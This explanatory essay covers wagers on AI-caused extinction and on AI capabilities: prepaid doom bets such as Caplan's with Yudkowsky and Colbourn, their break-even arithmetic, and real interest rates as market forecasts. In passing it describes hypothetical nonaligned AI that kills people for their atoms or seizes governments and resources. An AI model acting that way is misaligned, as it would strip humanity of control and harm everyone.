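# Bets on AI doom and AI capabilities: how they are built, priced and judged

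## Why an ordinary bet on human extinction cannot be settled

A bet on AI doom is a wager over whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some equally final loss, with a pessimist betting that it will against an optimist. The probability that AI destroys humanity is commonly written as p(doom). Economists who doubt the danger have proposed such bets to people who warn of it, on the principle that anyone who believes something so alarming should be willing to put money on it. Estimates of the risk of extinction differ enough to bet over. The revised text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5 percent in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of a catastrophe on that scale at about one in six, with AI contributing some ten percentage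 points.

In an ordinary bet, the loser pays the winner after the event, so someone who bets on human extinction can never collect. Suppose a pessimist puts up $100 against an optimist's $900 on the claim that AI will have killed everyone by 2040. If people are still around in 2040, she pays him $100. If they aren't, he owes her $900, but both of them are dead and he can't pay. She either loses $100 or gets nothing, and better odds don't help because she couldn't collect $900 million either. Someone completely certain of doom would expect to break even by taking her side of the bet, and anyone less certain would expect to lose money.

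The optimist collects if humanity survives and pays nothing if it doesn't, so he should take the bet at any odds, even if he privately thinks doom is 90 percent likely. His willingness to bet is therefore no evidence of what he believes.

In *Refuge Markets*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, called the difficulty obvious and concluded that speculators on the end of the world need something to trade now that keeps its value until as close to the end as possible. *Futarchy, Xrisks and Near Misses* partly disagrees, arguing that markets might outlast the disaster for a time because many catastrophes would leave survivors and others, such as a nuclear winter, would take a while to kill everyone. It sees a bigger problem in how little a market can do to correct people's beliefs about such risks. That seems right, and it also applies to a bet between two people. Someone who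 overestimates the danger can lose money repeatedly and may reconsider, but someone who underestimates it gets no correction until the catastrophe happens, when it is too late to be useful.

### Betting as a test of belief

Bryan Caplan, also an economist at George Mason, has tried to turn betting into a rule of intellectual conduct. He wrote the rule down on Econlib as *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), a pledge that imitates the oath of the Night's Watch in *Game of Thrones*. Whoever takes it promises, when someone challenges a claim, to bet on it, refine it or recant. The oath-taker also promises to give a probability on request, to state any reservations before the bet instead of after losing it, to pay promptly, and not to shame an opponent who loses. (Caplan allows a 3 percent chance that something in the oath is wrong.)

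His colleague Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan later that year in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), written in response to a dispute over the American presidential election. Nate Silver, who ran a forecasting model at the *New York Times*, gave Barack Obama about a three-in-four chance of winning. The television host Joe Scarborough thought the race was a toss-up and called Silver a joke. As The Week reported in *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver offered to bet $1,000 on Obama, later $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross. The *Times*'s public editor objected that the offer would help critics who wanted to paint Silver as a partisan. Tabarrok disagreed, arguing that a forecaster who trusts his model should accept either side of a modest bet at the odds it implies. He could toss a coin to decide which side to take, so he need not have any stake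 in one candidate. Loose talk normally costs nothing, but a loose talker who bets will lose more often than someone who knows the subject, so willingness to bet is some evidence of honest belief.

Caplan's own motive for betting is mostly to separate serious thinkers from frivolous ones. In *The Silence of the Bets*, he argued that the frivolous vastly outnumber the serious, and that a norm of betting encourages them to keep quiet so that serious thinkers can hear each other. He doesn't claim that one bet settles much. In a 2017 Econlib post, he compared a single win to a single tennis match, which a lucky player can win, and a long betting record to a tennis ranking.

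Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution* with Tabarrok, has resisted the betting norm for years. He fears that it would tax ideas in general, and he regards people's investment portfolios as their real bets. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the norm does tax thinking out loud, but only for people who refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism, and that a portfolio depends on too many questions at once to serve as a bet on most of them. Cowen also thinks small bets show very little. A professor can lose a few hundred dollars without hurting his finances, so the bet expresses loyalty, rather like cheering for a team.

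Tabarrok conceded in *Bets and Beliefs* that a bet does not always show what the bettor believes. The economist Noah Smith had made bets with two people and arranged them so that he could not lose overall, and neither showed what he believed. Tabarrok replied that few bets can be arranged this way, and that having to agree on terms makes people think harder and speak more precisely. Refusing to bet is ambiguous too. An essay on Econlib compares the usual taunt, that people who won't bet must be insincere, to boys daring a friend to pull a girl's ponytail. A friend who refuses may be afraid, but he may also just be kind.

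Of these arguments for betting, the one about precision seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the size of the stake. Two people who write down what would count as winning have to find out what they actually disagree about. The argument about sincerity is weaker for small sums, and for extinction it fails on one side. An ordinary doom bet can deter a pessimist from being glib, because he could lose money, but it can't deter an optimist, who would lose only if nobody were left to collect.

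Cowen asks why pessimists don't act on their beliefs in the stock market. *Betting on AI Risk* gives the two common answers. Some pessimists reply that they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Others reply that markets cannot price an event nobody can foresee. In the autumn of 2026, Liron Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, took up Cowen's question of why pessimists don't short the market, meaning sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. A simpler answer is that a short sale pays off only if other investors take fright while there is still time to spend the money. If share prices hold up until the last day, it pays nothing. A pessimist who shorts the market is therefore betting on what other investors will come to believe before the end, rather than on whether the end will come.

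### From odds to a probability

Suppose someone stakes an amount *a* to win an amount *b*. If the event has probability *p*, she gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *a* with probability 1 − *p*. She breaks even when

*p* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a*, which gives *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If one side stakes $100 on an event and the other stakes $900 against it, the bet's implied probability is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. If both sides are betting for the money, the one who backs the event must think it more than 10 percent likely, and the other must think it less likely than that. The odds don't show how far either belief is from 10 percent.

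Silver's offer shows how little a bet can reveal about a forecaster's beliefs. He proposed an even-money bet, which implies a probability of 50 percent, so the offer showed only that he thought Obama was the favourite, which everybody knew. Tabarrok meant the odds implied by Silver's model, between 3 and 4 to 1, which correspond to 75 to 80 percent. A forecaster who will take either side at those odds reveals his estimate fairly precisely.

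### When a dollar is not worth a dollar

The formula works only if a dollar won is worth as much as a dollar lost. That is close enough to true for an election, since $1,000 buys about the same groceries under either president. It is not true when the event itself changes how much the winner needs money or what money can buy.

Let *w* be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. The break-even probability is then *a*/(*a* + *wb*). In fire insurance, *w* is above 1 because money matters more to a homeowner whose house has just burned down. She can therefore sensibly pay a premium higher than the average payout she expects, and anyone who read the premium as her forecast would overestimate how likely she thinks a fire is.

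AI could instead lower *w* by making everybody rich. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income. On that assumption, a $100 stake to win $900 on such a boom has a break-even probability of 18 percent if incomes double and 53 percent if they rise tenfold, compared with 10 percent under the plain formula. As *w* falls towards zero, the break-even probability rises towards 100 percent. With extinction, *w* is zero, so the prize *b* drops out of the formula and no odds can make the bet worth taking.

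In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox lists several outcomes between a mild boom and extinction: an extreme utopia, an extreme dystopia, and a future in which technology has copied the bettors' minds thousands of times or merged them with others. In any of these, the bettors or the currency may be missing or too altered to recognise. Fox also points out that it is hard to infer people's beliefs from their ordinary financial behaviour. A young person who expects the economy as we know it to end in 2040 has no reason to save for retirement, whether she expects paradise or death, and most people who don't save simply fail to plan ahead.

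A reply to Fox's post also raised the bettor's own death. For the person making it, a bet that humanity will be extinct before 2040 is in effect a bet that either humanity or the bettor will be gone by then. Heirs can largely solve this problem, since an estate can collect a debt, but extinction would kill the heirs too. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds a similar difference in a model of how people weigh the present against the future. Having children can partly or fully offset the risk of one's own death, depending on the model's set-up, but not the risk of human extinction, which makes people more impatient. Someone who doubts that anybody will be alive to collect in 2040 therefore puts a lower value today on a promise of money that year.

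The possibility of extinction can also distort bets on other questions, if extinction would cancel them. *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With* illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 if the die comes up 4, 5 or 6 and nothing if it comes up 2 or 3. If it comes up 1, the deal is cancelled and the buyer gets her money back. The chance of a payout is one half, but the buyer can ignore the 1 because she loses nothing on it. Three of the five remaining numbers win, so she should pay up to 60 cents. An observer who took that price for the probability of a payout would be ten percentage points too high. Extinction has the same effect as the 1, because a dead buyer gets no refund but has no use for the money. Bettors who care only about money will therefore price only the futures in which bets are settled. A contract on extinction itself pays out in none of those futures,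 so it is worth nothing to them, however likely extinction is.

### Doom, capabilities and growth

Many bets about AI avoid most of these problems because they aren't bets on doom. Some are about what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, and others are about economic growth. A person can expect very powerful AI without expecting it to kill everyone. Matthew Barnett, who bet against Caplan on whether an AI could pass Caplan's economics exams, worked at the research organisation Epoch AI before joining Mechanize, according to Fortune. Mechanize aims to automate all work, and in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), say they expect explosive economic growth to follow. Yet in a forum comment Barnett put the chance that all intelligent life dies out this century at around 1 percent, though his figure for humans alone could be higher.

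In a bet on capabilities, both sides normally expect to be alive and solvent at the end. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the sceptic Freddie deBoer challenged Alexander, a well-known blogger, to bet on the next three years, after which either man could presumably pay. Fox and Hanson chose a harder question: which kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) will first control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson wins if that AGI derives closely from emulations of human brains, and otherwise Fox wins. They anticipated some of the trouble with money by agreeing that the loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a fund tracking large American companies is worth by then, and that the bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense.

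A bet on economic growth is settled by economic statistics, and people will still be alive to collect after a boom. Money has value whichever side wins, but an extra dollar matters less when everyone is richer. The winnings are therefore worth less to someone who bet on the boom than to the sceptic, who is paid in the poorer future.

A bet on doom is the only one of the three with an outcome that nobody survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it will destroy humanity, wants to prevent that outcome. He and Caplan still bet on it in 2017, with Caplan paying at the start. Caplan wrote in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if the world ended.

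## Paying the pessimist in advance

A pessimist who wins an ordinary doom bet can't spend her winnings, so prepayment gives her the money in advance. The optimist pays her on the day they agree the terms, which include a later date and a larger sum. She pays him the larger sum if humanity survives to that date, and otherwise owes him nothing.

Suppose he pays her $100 in 2026 and she promises him $200 in 2040.

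| | Humanity dies out before 2040 | Humanity survives to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | Has had $100 to spend and repays nothing | Has had $100 to spend and pays $200 |
| Optimist | Has gone without $100 since 2026 | Has gone without $100 since 2026 and receives $200 |

If the pessimist is right, she now gains money at the optimist's expense. In an ordinary doom bet, he could offer any odds at no cost to himself. Here he has to pay first, and the more likely he thinks extinction is, the less her promise is worth to him. If he thought it 90 percent likely, he would get back $20 on average for his $100, so he should refuse.

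The main question, whether humanity has died out, also needs no judge, because if the bettors are alive to argue about it, the answer is no.

*Betting on bad futures* explains the idea with Alice, who expects the world to end a year from tomorrow, and Bob, who doesn't. Bob gives Alice money today. If the world hasn't ended by then, she repays it with interest, plus a penalty for being wrong. Only the penalty is a wager in the usual sense, because any borrower would owe the principal and interest. A promise to pay back double is therefore a smaller bet than it sounds, especially over many years. The writer had offered such bets to coworkers who feared, apparently after seeing a film, that the world would end later that year, but none had accepted.

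### Gold, insurance and two early bets

Yudkowsky outlined a scheme of this kind in 2007, after seeing another poll on when the Singularity would arrive. The Singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines more intelligent than people transform the world beyond recognition. He thought such polls were worthless and suspected that a betting market might be slightly better. To avoid the problem of settling the bets, he proposed that people bet on when the stakes would become worthless.

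In his example, two people expect gold to lose all its value, one in 2020 and the other in 2030. From 2010 to 2020, the person who expects 2030 pays the other one ounce of gold a year. The person who expected 2020 then pays back two ounces a year until 2030. If gold becomes worthless in 2020, she has received ten ounces and repays nothing. If it holds its value until 2030, she has received ten and repaid twenty. If it becomes worthless in 2025, she has repaid ten and comes out even in ounces, and she has had the use of the gold in the meantime.

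Because the scheme used gold, Yudkowsky didn't have to define the end of the world. He wanted a date for any upheaval big enough to make gold worthless, whether it came from a plague, a hostile AI or a benevolent one, and he suggested asking the participants what they had in mind. That makes the scheme a poor test of doom in particular, since someone who expects paradise in 2020 would take the same side as someone who expects extinction. Hanson also objected that the market would only reveal interest rates, and Yudkowsky added a note conceding that the scheme wouldn't work.

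In September 2012 Garett Jones, another economist at George Mason, described a similar design, an "uninsurance policy", on Econlib. The pessimist acts as the insurer, collecting the premium now and paying out only if things turn out fine.

Jones imagined someone fairly sure that American government bonds would be worthless in a dozen years. She should find somebody who disagrees and persuade him to give her $1 today. If she is wrong, she owes him about $2 after twelve years if she has pledged some property as security, or maybe $4 if she hasn't. The buyer is confident that things will turn out fine, so the policy looks to him much like any other investment, and she need offer only a little more than the normal return. The difference between $2 and $4 compensates him for the risk that she won't pay, which Jones considered the hard part of the whole arrangement. He saw nothing odd in a policy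 that pays out on a happy event, since Lloyd's already offered hole-in-one insurance to cover the cost of a golfer's lucky shot. (One reader remarked that it is hard enough to get insurers to pay after the fact, let alone before it.)

In a comment on Jones's post, the pseudonymous writer gwern said that his idea was pretty much the same as Yudkowsky's in *The Apocalypse Bet*, and that neither man was necessarily original, since the idea might be economists' folklore. Jones's version is easier to use, though. It has one payment in each direction instead of twenty years of instalments, and the bet is between someone who expects a disaster and someone who doesn't, instead of two people who disagree about its date.

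By then Yudkowsky had taken the pessimist's side of two real bets. *Bets Registry*, by gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists their terms. In 2008 a commenter called Unknown paid him $10. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone designs a superintelligent AI without any regard for "Friendliness", his word for making an AI safe and good for people, and the world doesn't end. The bet has no deadline, so Yudkowsky keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such an AI. The bet therefore tests only whether a superintelligent AI built without care for safety would be fatal, not how soon one will come.

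The other bet dates from 2012, when a commenter called MixedNuts paid Yudkowsky $100 in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112. MixedNuts wins if the Earth still exists in its current form, most people have not moved their minds into computers, and disease, old age, work and natural birth all persist. MixedNuts proposed that Yudkowsky pay as soon as both of them were available, since they might have to be thawed out first. Yudkowsky would also win if an AI abolished disease and harmed nobody, so he is a pessimist here only in doubting that the present world will last.

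### The contract of January 2017

Caplan and Yudkowsky argued about AI ten months before they bet on it. Caplan challenged people who fear one catastrophe but not others to explain the difference. Yudkowsky responded with a list of statements and asked which of them Caplan denied, and Caplan (2016) reprinted his challenge on Econlib. The list began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so intelligence alone doesn't make it kind. Next came instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could harm people without hating them. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could use the atoms in human bodies. In a point-by-point reply, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but said the other statements under the orthogonality thesis had too much jargon for him to know whether he agreed.

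The paperclip argument helps explain why the two men could accept a crude test of who had won. Someone who expects an AI to use up everybody's atoms expects no survivors, while Caplan expects billions.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan (2017) published in full. For the bet to take effect, Caplan had to pay $100 before 1 February 2017, and he had already sent it by PayPal when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky owes him $200 if "nonaligned AI" (roughly, AI that does not pursue what people want) has not ended the world before 00:00 GMT on 1 January 2030.

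The $200 rises with the consumer price index, the standard American measure of the cost of living. If prices go up by 40 percent before the bet ends, Yudkowsky will owe $280. He provided for another index or a third party that both men accept, in case the government retired the index or it went "totally bogus under the Trump administration". The terms are meant to return twice what Caplan paid and to prevent any accident from making the sum ludicrously small or large. They set a deadline for Caplan's payment but none for Yudkowsky's.

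Whether humans survive decides the bet in most possible cases. If there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth", the world has not ended, and Yudkowsky wrote that Caplan would then have won unambiguously. The word "biological" excludes uploads, which are human minds copied into computers.

Yudkowsky wins outright only if no biological humans remain on the surface and an AGI outside human control is diverting the vast bulk of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" to "events of little humane value". The endowment is everything in the reachable universe that people and their descendants could use, and turning it into paperclips would be a typical waste of it. The contract thus combines two ideas of doom. Yudkowsky explained that he actually cares about the endowment, and that he took Caplan to be predicting, and caring about, the survival of people.

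If it is unclear whether nonaligned AGI has ended the world, Caplan and Yudkowsky will turn to a third party, who must give most weight to the fate of the endowment. Even then, Caplan wins if there are living humans on the Earth's surface. Fox and Hanson agreed to tolerate modest ambiguity in their bet on brain emulations and to call the bet off if there was more, which is simple when no money has changed hands. Had Caplan and Yudkowsky adopted that rule, they would still have had to decide what should happen to the $100, because in a prepaid bet one side already holds the other's money.

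Yudkowsky also distinguished an AI that is out of control from an AI in the wrong hands. Caplan wins if a person who controls an AGI specifically wants to end the world in a specific way and succeeds, but not if somebody builds an AGI and turns it loose because they think it's a great idea, which Yudkowsky said would not surprise him. The wording doesn't settle cases in between, such as a government ordering its AI to wipe out one enemy population with a virus that then kills everyone. A person would have been in control of the AI, but nobody would have wanted the world to end.

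Another clause prevents Yudkowsky from claiming in 2030 that the world only appears to have survived. The world counts as not ended if people still seem to be on the surface of the Earth and nobody definitely knows that anything like AGI has happened. Arguments that everyone is living in a simulation, or that a hidden AGI is deceiving everyone, make no difference. The condition about AGI was probably a drafting mistake. If companies have openly built AGI by 2030 and life goes on, the clause as written no longer applies, and Caplan would have to rely on the survival test alone, which should still be enough to settle the bet.

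The debt can remain after both men die. Caplan's claim passes to his heirs, or to anyone he has transferred it to, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if that person has inherited assets worth more than $200 from him. The debt rises with inflation but the $200 threshold does not, so an heir who received $210 could owe $280.

The last clause required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and is trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save it. Yudkowsky explained in a comment under the announcement that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan won all of his, so he asked for a bet that Caplan could win only if the world survived. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about what would happen before 2030.

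### Hard cases

Suppose an AI kills nearly everyone in 2029 and a few hundred people survive in Antarctica. Caplan wins, because the survivors are biological and on the surface, though most of us would call that the end of the world. Mark Bahner, who commented on the bet, pointed out that even a nuclear war started by an AI would not kill all humans, and he thought Caplan was taking easy money. The result is less certain if the survivors are in a deep bunker or on a space station, because they are not on the surface. A third party would then have to consider the endowment, and would probably decide for Yudkowsky if the AI had taken it.

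The deadline is just as strict. Caplan wins even if the last person dies on 2 January 2030, one day after it.

If a natural pandemic unrelated to AI kills everyone, or a murderer does so deliberately with an obedient AGI, Caplan wins under the bet's terms but won't be alive to collect. The clauses about causes and the endowment can affect the money only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface but someone who can pay still exists, such as an upload or an astronaut. Otherwise, they are mainly useful for showing what each man was predicting.

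If a benevolent AI arrived in 2028 and everybody chose to live in a computer, Caplan should still win. No biological humans would remain, but the endowment would be under benevolent control, so the outcome wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's definition of an ended world.

The contract is furthest from capturing what many pessimists fear in a scenario where humans survive but lose all power. An AI might take over every government and factory, start converting the rest of the solar system to its own purposes, and leave people on a few reserves. If that happened by 2030, almost everything would be lost by Yudkowsky's own account of what matters, but he would still owe Caplan $200.

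The survival test is still probably the best part of the contract, because anyone can check whether people exist. A contract that counted powerlessness as doom would match Yudkowsky's fears better, but it would be much harder to settle, since he and Caplan could argue for decades about whether people had lost control of their future.

### The second bet, with Greg Colbourn

It took Caplan nine years to find a second taker. In 2026 he paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. If the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), published in his newsletter *Bet On It* on 21 April 2026, presents the agreement as just made and spells the name "Colburn".

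Caplan wrote that Colbourn had accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky, but he quoted only the survival test, which he called the central term. The rest of the 2017 contract presumably applies too, though parts of it don't suit a second pessimist well. For example, Yudkowsky told the third party to put the endowment first because he personally cares about it most, and Colbourn may have other priorities.

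Caplan considers the new bet a much better deal for himself because he paid nine years later and the end date is the same. He waits less than four years to double his money, compared with the twelve years he gives for the first bet (it was nearly thirteen). Since he scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, he sees this as a faster return. He argues that anyone who fears AI should instead find his defeat even easier to foresee now than in 2017, because AI has since developed much faster than most people expected.

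Colbourn's bet is better for a pessimist than Yudkowsky's only if the news about AI has raised her estimate of doom by enough to make up for the shorter term. Yudkowsky wins if extinction comes at any time in a period of about 155 months, and Colbourn has only the last 44 of them. Faster progress may make each month look more dangerous to a pessimist, but there are far fewer months. Someone who thought in 2017 that the chance of doom before 2030 was 30 percent, and who still thinks so today, should like Colbourn's terms less, because she would owe double under either bet but would have the money for less than a third as long under his.

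Colbourn had already made a larger prepaid bet with someone else in 2024. The optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. These terms leave out the surface of the Earth, the endowment and the cause of death. They depend only on whether anyone who would owe the money is still alive, so the two sides have very little to argue about. Their weakness is that an accident that killed Colbourn and all his heirs would settle the bet as if the world had ended.

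## What the terms of a prepaid bet reveal about beliefs

Dividing the stakes of an ordinary bet gives its implied probability. In a prepaid bet, years pass between the two payments, and people have many reasons besides expecting doom to prefer money now to money later. The same terms can therefore suit people with very different beliefs.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the pessimist receives an amount *X* now and owes *kX*, in real terms, after *T* years if humanity survives. She spends the money at once, and she discounts later money at a yearly rate *d* for reasons other than doom. If *d* is 5 percent, a debt of $105 due in a year weighs on her like a debt of $100 due today. Let *p* be her probability of doom before the deadline. She will have to repay with probability 1 − *p*, so in today's money she expects the debt to cost her

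(1 − *p*) × *kX*/(1 + *d*)ᵀ.

She gains if that is less than the *X* she receives, which means that

*p* > 1 − (1 + *d*)ᵀ/*k*.

In the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, *k* is 2 and *T* is about 13. At a discount rate of 2 percent, (1.02)¹³ is about 1.29, and half of that is about 0.65, so a pessimist gains if she thinks doom is more than 35 percent likely. The table gives the break-even probability at other discount rates, and also covers Colbourn's 2026 bet and an imaginary bet with a much larger repayment.

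| Yearly discount rate, apart from doom | Repay double after 13 years (2017 bet) | Repay double after 3.67 years (2026 bet) | Repay tenfold after 13 years (imaginary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 43% | 48% | 89% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 87% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 81% |

Someone who accepts the 2017 terms might need to think doom is 43 percent likely or only 6 percent likely, depending on her discount rate, which nobody else can observe. At a discount rate of about 5.5 percent, the threshold reaches zero, and she gains even if she thinks doom is impossible. The discount rate matters much less in the 2026 bet, because it has less than four years to compound, and in the imaginary bet, because the repayment is so large. Acceptance therefore reveals more about a person's beliefs when the deadline is short or the repayment is large.

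A discount rate of 5.5 percent is less extreme than it may sound, because it can reflect more than impatience. An elderly bettor who doesn't care about her heirs should add her yearly chance of dying. A young bettor may expect to be richer later. If she expects her real income to double in 13 years, and this halves the value of an extra dollar to her, then paying $200 in 2030 costs her no more than paying $100 today, and she breaks even on the 2017 bet without fearing AI.

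An optimist who would otherwise spend his money today gains if his probability of doom is below his threshold. The two bettors need not disagree about anything. Suppose both put doom before 2030 at 20 percent, but she discounts later money at 5 percent and he discounts it at 1 percent. Her threshold is 6 percent and his is 43 percent, so both expect to profit.

### How the probability can drop out

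We have assumed so far that the pessimist can get cash only through the bet, and that the optimist's only other use for his $100 is to spend it. Most people can also save and borrow, in which case *p* may drop out of the calculation.

Suppose Caplan would otherwise have invested his $100 at a real return of 2 percent. If humanity survived, he would have about $129 after 13 years, while the bet would pay him $200. Neither would be of any use to him if humanity didn't survive. So as long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, he should prefer the bet to the investment whether he thinks doom 1 percent likely or 90 percent likely. If he thought it 90 percent likely, he might do better to spend the $100 at once than to save it in any form.

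Suppose Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at a real rate of 3 percent. He would owe about $147 in 2030 if humanity survived, and would repay nothing otherwise, because no lender would be left to collect. Under the bet he owes $200 if humanity survives, so the loan is cheaper, even for someone 99 percent sure of doom. At 8 percent a year, he would owe $272 on the loan, and the bet would be cheaper.

The bet therefore suits both men if Caplan's savings earn less than 5.5 percent in real terms and Yudkowsky's borrowing costs more than that. Two people with identical views about AI could both benefit from such a bet if their savings and borrowing rates differed in this way.

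Hanson raised this objection to Yudkowsky's gold scheme in 2007. An interest rate reflects both people's wish to have things sooner and their doubts about whether the promised payment will ever arrive, and he thought the two would be very hard to separate. In the 2017 bet, the combined rate is 5.5 percent a year. That could be 2 percent ordinary discounting and a yearly risk of doom of a little over 3 percent, or 5 percent ordinary discounting and a yearly risk of under half a percent.

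Yudkowsky replied that it might still be interesting to see whether a market whose participants were actually thinking about the Singularity would arrive at a different interest rate. He also saw a moral difference between a bet and a loan. He wouldn't be comfortable taking a loan in the expectation that the world would change beyond recognition before it fell due, unless the banker understood this. A bet would put the disagreement in the open. Another reader saw nothing wrong with such a loan, since a bank that privately expected falling prices wouldn't warn its mortgage customers either. Hanson answered that nobody could make traders think about one particular topic, because they would think about whatever helped them estimate the price. Yudkowsky later conceded in a comment telling his past self to move on.

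He was right to concede the point for a market. If apocalypse bets paid much more than bonds, investors with no opinion about AI would buy them until the extra return only covered the risk of default. His moral argument is stronger for a bet between two people. A pessimist who thinks it dishonest to take a bank loan because she expects doom has ruled out the cheap loan. The bet may be her only way to get the money, so her probability of doom again affects the terms she would accept.

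The same dispute came up when the 2017 bet was announced. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to pay his mortgage after the end of the world either. He agreed that it made sense as a way for two prominent intellectuals to go on record, but thought that without the public debate it was just a loan. Another commenter asked Caplan what the bet was currently worth to him, because so many things affected its value that outsiders could infer little about anyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky's side was even harder to interpret, since he plainly hoped to lose.

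Caplan himself described the agreement as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent a year, because at that rate he could turn $100 into $200 without betting. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

Colbourn's bet requires him to repay twice the stake after about 44 months, a real return of about 21 percent a year. Hardly any saver can count on that, so Caplan should welcome the terms at almost any probability of doom if he trusts Colbourn to pay and would have saved the money anyway. It is much harder to explain why Colbourn, the pessimist, accepted them, because anyone who can borrow at a real rate of 10 percent would save money by doing that instead, however much he fears AI. If Colbourn could have borrowed at a lower rate, he presumably wanted something besides the cash, such as publicity for his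 cause.

Caplan treated a rise in interest rates and the end of the world as separate threats to his $100. The two may be connected, because people who expect the world to end have little reason to save.

### Real interest rates as a forecast

A government bond buyer is in much the same position as Caplan. She pays now and gets her money back with interest only if the government still exists to pay her and she is alive to spend it. One reader of the 2007 exchange looked up the yields on US Treasury bonds, which are the yearly returns from holding the bonds until they mature. Bonds due in 2027 yielded about 0.2 percentage points more than bonds due in 2017, and bonds due in 2037 yielded less than those due in 2027. He took this as a clear sign that investors expected no apocalypse.

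In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, developed the idea in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If investors expected AI to kill everyone, they would see less point in saving. If they expected it to make everyone rich, they would also save less, or borrow, because they would need the money less later. In either case lenders would be scarce, and real interest rates would have to rise to attract them. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating it. They thought investors were decisively rejecting the idea that it would arrive within ten years.

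The reasoning follows a textbook formula called the Ramsey rule. In a simple version,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × growth rate of consumption.

The number *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar. In that case, impatience of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent give a real interest rate of 3 percent. Adding a yearly extinction risk of 3 percent raises the rate to 6 percent. With growth of 30 percent and no extinction risk, the rate is 31 percent.

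*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version, uses the same 30 percent benchmark. It defines aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. The paper explains why interest rates are a better guide to investors' beliefs than share prices. Doom would lower share prices, but a boom could raise or lower them, because companies would earn more while investors would discount those earnings at a higher rate.

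Much of the evidence in the paper concerns growth. Economists usually estimate real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, and some earlier work had found little connection between those estimates and growth. Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are already close to real rates. They compared these yields with growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates came before faster growth. They warned that these results are only correlations and that the periods overlap. They found a similar relationship using professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. None of this tests the prediction about extinction as directly, because there has been no period when bond investors widely expected extinction.

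A 10 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over 30 years, is a yearly risk of about 0.35 percent. According to the formula, it would raise real rates by about a third of a percentage point, and investors could easily attribute a change that small to government borrowing or central bank policy. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't expect imminent doom or explosive growth, but poor evidence against a one-in-ten chance of doom this century.

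Critics also doubted that investors who did expect transformative AI would move interest rates. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect what investors know, but *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* points out that a bet on higher rates ties up an investor's capital until she is either dead or too rich for the money to matter. A well-informed investor would therefore just spend more, but her spending is far too small to affect world capital markets. That would take something like tens of millions of people changing their habits.

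This objection is stronger for doom than for growth. An investor who correctly predicts a boom can sell her position at a profit once others notice and still enjoy the money. But a bet on doom through interest rates has the same weakness as a short sale.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If AI brings products nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people might save more to afford them. The prediction that growth raises interest rates is most likely to hold if people simply get more of what they already have.

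### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of interest rates depends on so many things that changes on particular dates may be easier to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines what happened to American bond yields when companies released new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. Long-term yields should move if investors learn something about the future of AI from a release and think AI could transform the economy or end it.

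Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models.

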